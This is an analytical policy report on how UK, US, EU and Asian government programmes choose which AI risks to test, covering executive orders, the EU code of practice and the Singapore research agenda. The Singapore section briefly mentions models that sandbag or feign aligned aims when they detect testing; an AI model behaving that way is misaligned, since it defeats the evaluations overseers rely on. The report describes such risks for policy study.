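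Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, set a threshold, and design a voluntary framework for developers.

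For a developer that takes part, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities using the classified benchmark.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
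4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from this limited release, which may come well before the public release. The order also bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer can decline to take part, and the section gives the government no power to block a release.

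NIST has only a small part in this arrangement. The three lead agencies must consult its director, among other officials, when they design the process, but the order does not name the director as an adviser on whether a particular model is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the NSA's leading role a "significant institutional choice". It pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet secret criteria, and that the public will not have the chance to comment that it usually gets when federal agencies set standards.

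The order also covers fewer risks than the centre's mandate. Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so the order would not cover a model that gave substantial help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The centre can still test for biological and chemical risks, but the results do not count towards the one formal designation the order creates.

The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing "an apparent shift" from safety under Biden to security under Trump. It gives aligning AI with human values as an example of a safety concern and protecting AI from outside attack as an example of a security concern. The security example does not fit section 3 well, because the benchmark measures what a model could do to other people's computers. The Service also says the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria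 are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The administration's actions that summer gave companies less choice than its order had. It forced Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Semafor's *white house limits openai model release* reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to government-approved users.

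The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the restrictions took effect. Transformer concluded that the centre's findings had little influence on the decision. The Commerce Department formally made the decision while presidential advisers and business leaders argued over it. If that is right, the government had technical evidence but did not rely on it much, even for a cyber risk central to its own agenda.

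On 3 August five Democratic senators complained to the administration about an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" and asked for an unclassified explanation. MeriTalk, citing Axios, reported that the White House had met its deadline for the voluntary framework but had not disclosed what was in it or when companies would start using it.

### The halt in public reports

By 9 June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told the centre to stop releasing assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times relied on unnamed people, who said the centre was still testing models internally. Transformer's two sources gave the same account in July.

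Administration officials disagreed about the reason for the halt. Some took it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and some were annoyed that the order appeared to give a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI argued for keeping the centre's powers and giving it more resources.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, also objected. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential for cyber threats, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

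Five months later, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre had stopped publishing its research. However, the dates show that the centre and its parent agency continued to release some documents.

| Date | Publication or event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models | Assessment of Chinese models |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Assessment of a Chinese model |
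| 9 June 2026 | Wall Street Journal reports the halt | |
| After 16 June 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 16 October 2026 | Practices for control incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
| 28 October 2026 | DualChem, which Scale AI built and published | Benchmark, with the centre's advice |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft guide to evaluating uplift | Guidance |

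Most of these documents are compatible with the halt because they give guidance, whereas officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments. The exception is the assessment of GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, so the centre must have completed the assessment after the halt began. Officials may have lifted the halt before the assessment appeared, or they may have exempted Chinese models because the Action Plan called for those results to be public.

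The Associated Press's description is therefore too broad if it covers everything the centre produces. It is more accurate for the centre's tests of American frontier models. None of the later documents in the table is a government assessment of an American company's model, the kind to which the centre has special access before release.

### The White House and the Super Intelligence Force

The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The centre, which receives $10 million a year, had no permanent leader. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

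Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, or alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The second argument has some merit, since the centre's distance from the White House had not given it much influence. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US centre found. The comparison is crude because it counts only what the companies chose to publish. But the critics' concern has a precedent in the June halt, when White House officials kept the centre's findings from the public without needing formal control over its staff.

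No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities. A bill before the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer argues that this would help protect the centre from political pressure. The bill would also make the centre's current focus more durable, since it would largely let the centre continue its existing work.

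On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. That autumn the centre added the term to its name and became CAISSI.

On 4 October, Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that appointments like Clayton's frame model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

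The force's reported charter is somewhat broader than that criticism suggests. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, one of its three vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency. The force has 120 days, until early 2027, to report to Trump on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. It will also consider whether AI companies should have to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. However, a report on civil liberties would not by itself require anyone to test a model for discrimination or loss of privacy.

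The administration has also asked companies to do more of the checking themselves. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Members of the force met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for internal controls. Those controls should ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so the administration's plans now cover a form of loss of control.

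However, the auditors will work for the companies they examine. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, told the Associated Press in November that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluation systems or hiring outside evaluators.

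## Programmes with wider or different lists: the European Union, Asia and the international network

The European Union's programme is harder to redirect than the British or American one because its list of risks starts from a law, the AI Act, which names fundamental rights among the things advanced models may endanger. Experts and officials still had to decide how much testing this required, and lawmakers, companies and campaigners fought over their decision.

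### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models on scientific advice. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

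Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model.

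A risk can meet one of these conditions but not another. If thousands of employers use hiring tools built on one biased model, the harm to fundamental rights could be very large. But older and weaker models are biased too, so it is debatable whether the risk is "specific to" the most advanced capabilities. Much of the later dispute was about how to interpret "specific to".

### What a company must assess under the code

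The Act leaves the details of testing to a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). A company can follow the code or show in some other way that it complies with the law. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement that appears with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter on systemic risks for only about 5 to 15 companies.

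Every company that signs must assess four "specified" risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including cases where a model makes weapons much easier to develop or obtain.
- Loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks.
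- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The first three also appear in the British and American programmes. Harmful manipulation goes beyond security in the narrow sense, since the drafters were also concerned about damage to democratic processes and the exploitation of people because of characteristics such as race or sex.

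For other risks, the company first lists those that could be systemic, using examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, limits on free expression and the concentration of power. It then analyses each risk and decides whether it is systemic. One essential condition is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

A company might find that its model recommends less ambitious careers to poorer teenagers, much as the UK institute found in its 2024 test. The company must consider discrimination when it draws up its list of possible risks. If it concludes that weaker models have the same flaw, it can decide that the risk is not systemic and stop there. If it concludes that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios of how the harm could occur, run up-to-date evaluations, estimate probability and severity, and decide before release whether the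 risk is acceptable. It must always take these further steps for cyber offence.

For the four specified risks, the company must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. For the remaining risks, it can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility makes sense for discrimination, because a model might progress from finding simple software flaws to finding difficult ones, but it does not become more discriminatory in similarly orderly steps.

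The filter also limits outside scrutiny. The code generally requires independent evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards, and it treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. But these requirements apply only to risks that the company has identified as systemic, so if it screens out discrimination, the code does not require anyone else to test for it.

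Fundamental rights matter again after release, because the rules on serious incidents cover them. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, or for an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A company could therefore have to report a case of discrimination that it never tested for. It must also take such incidents into account when it next compiles its list. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on somebody noticing the incident, and a rejected job applicant rarely knows how the same tool treated other applicants.

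### The dispute over discrimination

Earlier drafts gave discrimination more weight. The second draft required companies to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, according to Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. The Commission released the third draft on 11 March 2025 (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*). That draft moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration". Meyer reported that the official summary described these as additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

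| Risk | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory, as loss of human oversight | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Companies must consider it, and assess it fully if they judge it systemic |
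| Privacy | Not on the compulsory list | Optional | Same as discrimination |

One of the drafters' two reasons for the change was their reading of the statute. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* describes their apparent view that human-rights risks are not among the main risks arising from the high-impact capabilities of powerful models. When the final code appeared, the chairs likewise called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the Act's definition, and asked the Commission to state clearly that the obligations cover only risks specific to frontier AI.

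The drafters also argued that other laws would deal with these risks better. They pointed to the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest technology companies.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, answered both points in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the drafters had added a second hurdle. In its view, a model that crosses the legal threshold is already likely to have a large impact, so its provider should assess the harms that come from its scale as well as those that come from new abilities. CDT also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.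 It argued that in this case a fundamental-rights risk does result from greater capability.

That research weakens the claim that bias is unrelated to capability. It does not quite meet the drafters' test, because a bias that gets worse as models grow can still exist in small models. But the drafters' reading, that a risk must be more or less unique to frontier models, would also exclude most harms to fundamental rights, which makes it hard to see why the legislators mentioned those rights in the definition.

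CDT's case against relying on other laws is stronger, because it identifies who would be left without a duty:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and not to the models inside them. The maker of a high-risk hiring tool has to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or technical information, and it may be unable to correct a bias in somebody else's model. The draft also did not require the model's developer to share what it had done to detect bias.
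- The GDPR applies to some models, but European data protection authorities had said that they would judge case by case whether a model was anonymous and therefore outside the law.
- The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

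A wider group of campaigners made a related complaint in the *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). They warned that if a model provider had not selected an optional risk, it could withhold information about that risk from the European companies that use its models. They also thought the draft would be a poor basis for technical standards because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information.

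Some critics questioned the compulsory list itself. CDT (2024) had objected to an earlier draft because it prioritised theoretical safety risks "of unclear likelihood" over current harms backed by evidence. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open AI models, repeated its concerns about the selected risks in its response, *EU AI Act*, and favoured focusing on more immediate problems over predictions about technology years ahead. Restoring discrimination to the list would not have been enough to satisfy this objection.

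On 25 March 2025 a group of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act told Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, in a letter that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed legal text through a code of practice. The first signatory, Brando Benifei, told Meyer that he thought there was pressure from the United States, whose vice-president had attacked European technology rules in Paris the month before. Benifei was a party to the dispute and offered no evidence that the pressure had changed the draft. The drafters also had a legal argument that did not depend on American pressure, and Virkkunen had previously said that the EU applied its rules consistently to companies from every country.

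The final code, published that July, made a small concession to the critics. It no longer said that companies "may choose" to look at these risks, and it required signatories to draw on them when compiling their lists. But it did not return discrimination to the compulsory list, and it kept the condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The company that makes the model decides first whether a risk meets that condition.

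### What the AI Office has bought

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Neither the UK institute nor the US centre has comparable powers.

The AI Office planned to hire contractors to help with much of the technical work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a tender worth €9.08 million, split into six lots. Four lots match the code's compulsory risks, and a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, which usually means harms arising from how people and institutions use a technology. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets the same basic tasks for all five. Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to model how a risk might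 turn into harm, and they also help to develop evaluations.

The first contractors announced their work early in 2026. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will test how far AI might help people carry out attacks of these kinds and regularly brief the Commission, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. It is also a subcontractor on harmful manipulation, for which it will try to break models' safeguards. Another member of the group, SecureBio (2026), is developing the biological threat evaluations and already had a contract with the US centre for similar work.

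SecureBio's two contracts help explain why programmes with different mandates can end up with similar tests. Few organisations can build a credible evaluation of biological threats, so governments that want one will probably approach the same specialists. This could make results easier to compare across the Atlantic, but a mistake in one test could also appear in both programmes.

The sociotechnical work is the clearest sign that the AI Office wants to test for more than the four compulsory risks. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy working on this lot, describes it in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) as covering risk modelling and evaluation. The AI Office had earlier invited experts to a workshop on evaluating general-purpose models. BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks* lists discrimination,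 infringements of privacy and disinformation among the workshop's subjects, alongside cyber offence and loss of control. The office therefore appears to be preparing to examine risks that companies can screen out of their own assessments.

These contracts are evidence of what the AI Office intends to test, but they show little about how well it will do so. A shortage of staff may limit its testing. The code's chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that its existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development. They recommended following the example of the UK institute, which had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind despite having no regulation to enforce.

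### The Singapore Consensus

In Asia, the broadest recent statement of what testers should study came from a meeting that Singapore organised on 18 and 19 May 2026. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), was published in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, and Casper and Mindermann were two of its three lead writers.

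The contributors included staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, India's electronics and IT ministry and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. People from the UK institute and the EU's AI Office also took part. All contributed as individuals, and the report is a non-binding research agenda. It is good evidence of what specialists from these countries could agree was worth studying, but weak evidence of what any one government tests.

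The report groups its recommendations for policymakers into seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control. Several of these would fall outside a programme limited to national security. The report justifies including them by citing actual incidents. Non-consensual sexual images made with AI have increased greatly, and language models have been involved in suicides, in some cases after supporting a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs and plans.

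The contributors treat risk assessment as a single subject that covers evaluating systems, assessing their effects in the world and assessing loss of control, but the methods differ a good deal from one risk to another. For biological weapons, they want uplift studies, with agreed levels at which the risk becomes unacceptable. For mental health, they recommend quick, broad screening before a model's release, followed by real-world trials in which the developer gradually admits more users, as in a clinical trial. Developers would then monitor use for signs that a user is vulnerable.

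The contributors want loss-of-control evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and might sandbag or pretend to share its developer's aims. They also want researchers to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems, since people may not understand how that supervision works. A programme that adopted the whole agenda would need biologists, clinical researchers and specialists in deceptive model behaviour. Adding social harms to an existing set of automated tests would not be enough.

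In some areas, more testing may not be the main need. The report describes the science of preventing child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature. The main gaps are common standards, companies that adopt them, and safeguards that users cannot remove from a model they have downloaded. The contributors also believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A government with limited money therefore has reason to ask whether a new evaluation would achieve as much as getting companies to use an existing one.

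Language matters more in this agenda than in the British and American remits. The contributors call for benchmarks that measure safety across many languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil or Korean, which is a practical concern for countries whose citizens often use AI in other languages. This applies to security risks as much as to social ones, since an attacker can also switch languages.

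Discrimination and privacy, which were contentious in the EU, do not have separate headings among the seven areas. The Singapore agenda is therefore broad in a different way from the European one. The AI Act's definition covers risks to fundamental rights, while the Singapore report focuses more on incidents and the lack of trust that discourages organisations from using AI. The incident guidance from Japan's institute has a similar practical emphasis.

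### The international network

India and China contributed experts in Singapore, but the UK's AI Security Institute lists neither as a member of the main international group of government testers. The ten members it lists are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They formed the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

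In December 2025 the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. The British government said in DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new focus reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

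The new name describes a method but doesn't specify what to measure, which suits a group whose members disagree about that. The EU has to consider fundamental rights, the British technology secretary had told his institute not to focus on bias, and the US centre tests for foreign political bias. They can still agree on how to run a test and report its results. The US centre, then called CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting and reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. It also wrote of the wish to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", so at least one member had political aims for the technical work.

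Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science continued the discussion in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The network's resulting guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated evaluation of large language models, including how to set an evaluation's objectives and choose suitable tests.

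Shared methods are useful to any programme, whatever risks it tests for, but starting with automated evaluation probably helps some programmes more than others. An automated test can check whether a model finds a software flaw, refuses a dangerous request or gives different advice to rich and poor teenagers. It is much less suited to measuring whether months of conversation leave a lonely person worse off. If the network stopped at automated tests, members that wanted to study effects on users would get limited help from it.

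A network member's published findings could also influence what companies have to assess under European law, even if that member has no power over those companies at home. When companies list risks under the code, they must take account of relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose, and the code gives the network, under its old name, as an example.

### What comes from law and what from politics

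The European programme covers fundamental rights because the law includes them in its definition of systemic risk. The Commission and the drafters could decide how hard it should be for discrimination to count as a systemic risk, but they could not remove fundamental rights from the definition. The Act also gives the AI Office its powers to obtain models and order recalls. In Britain and the United States, by contrast, ministers and presidents changed the testing agenda without passing a law.

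The choice of the four compulsory risks owes more to the drafters' judgement. Legislators had not written that short list into the Act's definition, and the second draft shows that the drafters once thought discrimination could belong on it. It is uncertain whether American pressure influenced the change. The AI Office also chose to pay for sociotechnical evaluations, which widened the programme.

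The network probably changed its name for political reasons, although the official announcement does not mention any. The British and American bodies, two of its most prominent members, had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

The European list could change again without an amendment to the AI Act. The chairs recommended that the Commission review the code regularly, for example every two years, and a revision could make discrimination a compulsory risk again or remove harmful manipulation from the list.

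## How a programme decides what to test

Laws, ministerial letters and executive orders set the limits of a testing programme, but officials still have to choose which risks within those limits get staff and computing time. They explain part of that choice in public, and outsiders have to infer the rest from what the programme did and when. These inferences are weaker because several pressures often favour the same choice.

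### The reasons that programmes publish

The main published criterion is how severe a harm would be. A programme that can prevent only some harms has good reason to start with those that would hurt the most people. The AI Security Institute writes scenarios of serious harm with specialists from elsewhere in government, then works out which abilities a model would need for each scenario to happen. For loss of control, its staff borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. The team then divides each worrying ability into smaller ones and builds tests for them, as it did for self-replication.

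This method suits risks that end in a recognisable catastrophe. A team using it could overlook the harm from thousands of slightly unfair hiring decisions, even if the total were large, because there is no single accident to work back from. The institute does not give this as a reason for leaving out bias, and it may not have played a part.

The other main published reason is that some tests need knowledge or access that only a state has. The British government made this argument when it founded the institute. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes an American test that needed such access. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tried the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems, and it found some vulnerabilities within hours.

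Accounts of the result differ. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press said that finding flaws within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. The difference matters for setting priorities, because a flaw that a model can find but not exploit is a much smaller threat.

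State expertise is a strong reason for governments to test weapons knowledge and classified networks, but a weaker reason for them to leave bias testing to outsiders, who need funding and, for unreleased models, access.

The institute also says it has adjusted its programme in response to changes in AI capabilities and to "government and international priorities", but it does not explain how much weight it gave them.

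### The pressures that outsiders can only infer

A programme without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September 2026 that the UK institute might not get the two companies' latest systems. It would have been the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reported that anonymous sources had told Politico the White House had asked both companies to withhold their models from the British until the US government had tested them. In a letter, the institute confirmed only that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

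By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan, the AI minister, was confident this would continue, but conceded that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Developers are still likely to grant access more readily for some kinds of test than for others, although the dispute does not show this because it was over whole models. A company benefits when a government team finds a weakness in its safeguards before criminals do, and the institute offers itself to developers as an "independent technical partner". A finding of discrimination could also help a company, but it brings bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. Evaluators who depend on developers' goodwill therefore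 have a reason to emphasise the tests that companies want. They depend on it less when testing for many social harms, because they can study a released chatbot as ordinary customers.

Early access is also brief, which favours tests that produce a score quickly. The institute values its automated cyber tests partly because it can run them soon after a model arrives. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noted in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

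AgentHarm, a benchmark the UK institute published in 2025, is a good example of a test that suits these conditions. It gives AI agents harmful tasks and records whether they refuse. The institute found that leading models were surprisingly willing to comply with malicious requests, even without a jailbreak. It now uses the benchmark and private tasks to test models' safeguards before release. Running an existing test on the next model takes relatively few resources, while a study of lonely users needs new volunteers and more time.

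Ease of scoring is only part of how a programme decides what to test. The institute's 2024 test for bias in career advice gave clear percentages and needed no volunteers, but Kyle still told the institute not to focus on bias.

The departments that host and fund a programme have their own concerns, so an equalities ministry would probably ask for different tests from the Home Office. When Kyle set up the criminal misuse team, he paired it with the Home Office. The institute then worked with government partners to write its questions about crime, and it planned to share the results to help set priorities for law enforcement.

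Funding can also come with a stated purpose. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The government justified the funding by saying that the country must be resilient to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", as quoted in AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's managers know this is what ministers said the money was for, though they may be free to spend some of the institute's share on other risks.

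The US centre's budget is about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press, so it would have to leave most risks untested whatever its mandate covered. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409, which created the classified cyber benchmark, relies on money that Congress had already approved. It is unclear what the agencies will give up to pay for the new work.

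Ministers' politics affect which risks go to testers and which go to lawmakers. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the government's responsibility begins with protecting people from "new social harms". His examples included a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. He discussed the AI Security Institute in terms of technical standards and understanding how AI systems behave.

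A minister may prefer a ban to a test because a ban is a visible achievement and a test may produce an awkward result. The division between banning and testing also has a practical reason, since a government that has decided to ban a practice does not need an evaluation to establish that it is harmful. Discrimination is harder to handle with a ban because it is often already illegal, and an employer may not know that a hiring tool is biased until somebody tests it.

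Sudden events can override all of this. Executive Order 14409 followed the alarm over Mythos in the spring of 2026. The timing makes a connection likely, and Rosen and O'Brien say the order adopts several recommendations from "After Mythos", a memo from their institute. The timing does not show that the tests on classified systems prompted the order, because Warner revealed the tests nine days after Trump signed it and the official gave no date for them.

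More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders later told the government that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the administration to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the difference between Mythos and other models. If they were right, several models had this ability, and officials were focusing on Mythos partly because it had received the most publicity.

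Events that happen close together can also be mistaken for cause and effect. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Britain announced its £120 million two days later. Governments rarely prepare a budget package in two days, so the security incidents of the preceding months are a more likely cause than the PHP scare. Discrimination seldom produces an emergency of this kind, because the harm accumulates through many separate decisions.

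### A worked example

The published criteria leave a good deal of room for judgement. The UK institute gives no weights for its criteria. It intends to gather views on the "severity and prevalence" of risks, but does not say how it would weigh one against the other.

Suppose a programme scores each risk by multiplying four numbers: the harm if the event happens, its probability in a given year, the share of the harm that testing could avert, and the share of that benefit that nobody else would provide. The figures below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

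| | Cyber attack | Discrimination, partly covered by others | Discrimination, covered by nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Yearly probability | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share that testing could avert | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share that nobody else would avert | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Score | 10 | 3 | 12 |

If other bodies would avert three quarters of the discrimination anyway, cyber attack scores more than three times as high as discrimination. If nobody else covers discrimination, its score rises from 3 to 12 and it ranks first, although neither risk has become more or less severe. The two risks tie when other bodies would avert about 17% of the discrimination.

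When Kyle said that his department was already dealing with bias through other initiatives, he was in effect claiming that this last number is low. His decision could be reasonable or mistaken depending on whether he was right, even if everyone agreed that a major cyber attack would be worse than biased software.

The ranking also depends on the yearly probability of a cyber attack, which nobody can measure well. Cyber attack stays ahead if that probability is above 3% with discrimination at 3, or above 12% with discrimination at 12. Discrimination happens every year, so its probability is easy to set at 1, while estimates for an unprecedented attack rest mostly on judgement.

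The formula leaves out two considerations. The first is the size of the worst outcome. The formula gives the same score to a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 and a certain loss of 100, but a government may reasonably fear the one-in-ten chance more, because a country might not recover easily from a very large loss. This is a reason to give more weight to cyber attack. The second is that early tests for a risk usually reveal more than later ones. The UK institute already has dozens of automated cyber tests, and a new one might add less than a first serious test of a risk it has neglected. A programme could therefore rank cyber attack first and still do more good by spending its next £1 million on discrimination.

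### Whether the public expects a security focus

Kyle also justified the change by saying it brought the institute "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no survey. The claim is hard to check because it is about what people expect of a particular kind of body. A poll only on which AI risks worry people most would not settle it, since someone might worry more about discrimination than about biological weapons and still think that a government laboratory should test for weapons while a regulator deals with discrimination.

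The institute has surveyed more than 1,000 people about chatbots that behave like humans. Most UK respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human. This is some evidence that people care about how AI treats ordinary users, including when no criminal or hostile state is involved. But the survey measured opinions about chatbots' behaviour, so it does not show whether Kyle is right about what the institute should test.

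Later ministers have described public concern more broadly, also without citing surveys. In October 2026, Narayan spoke of people's anxiety about their jobs and their children's future. The following month, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had become a prominent issue with "unbelievable" speed since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times. He could not infer from growing attention to AI which risks people wanted the institute to put first.

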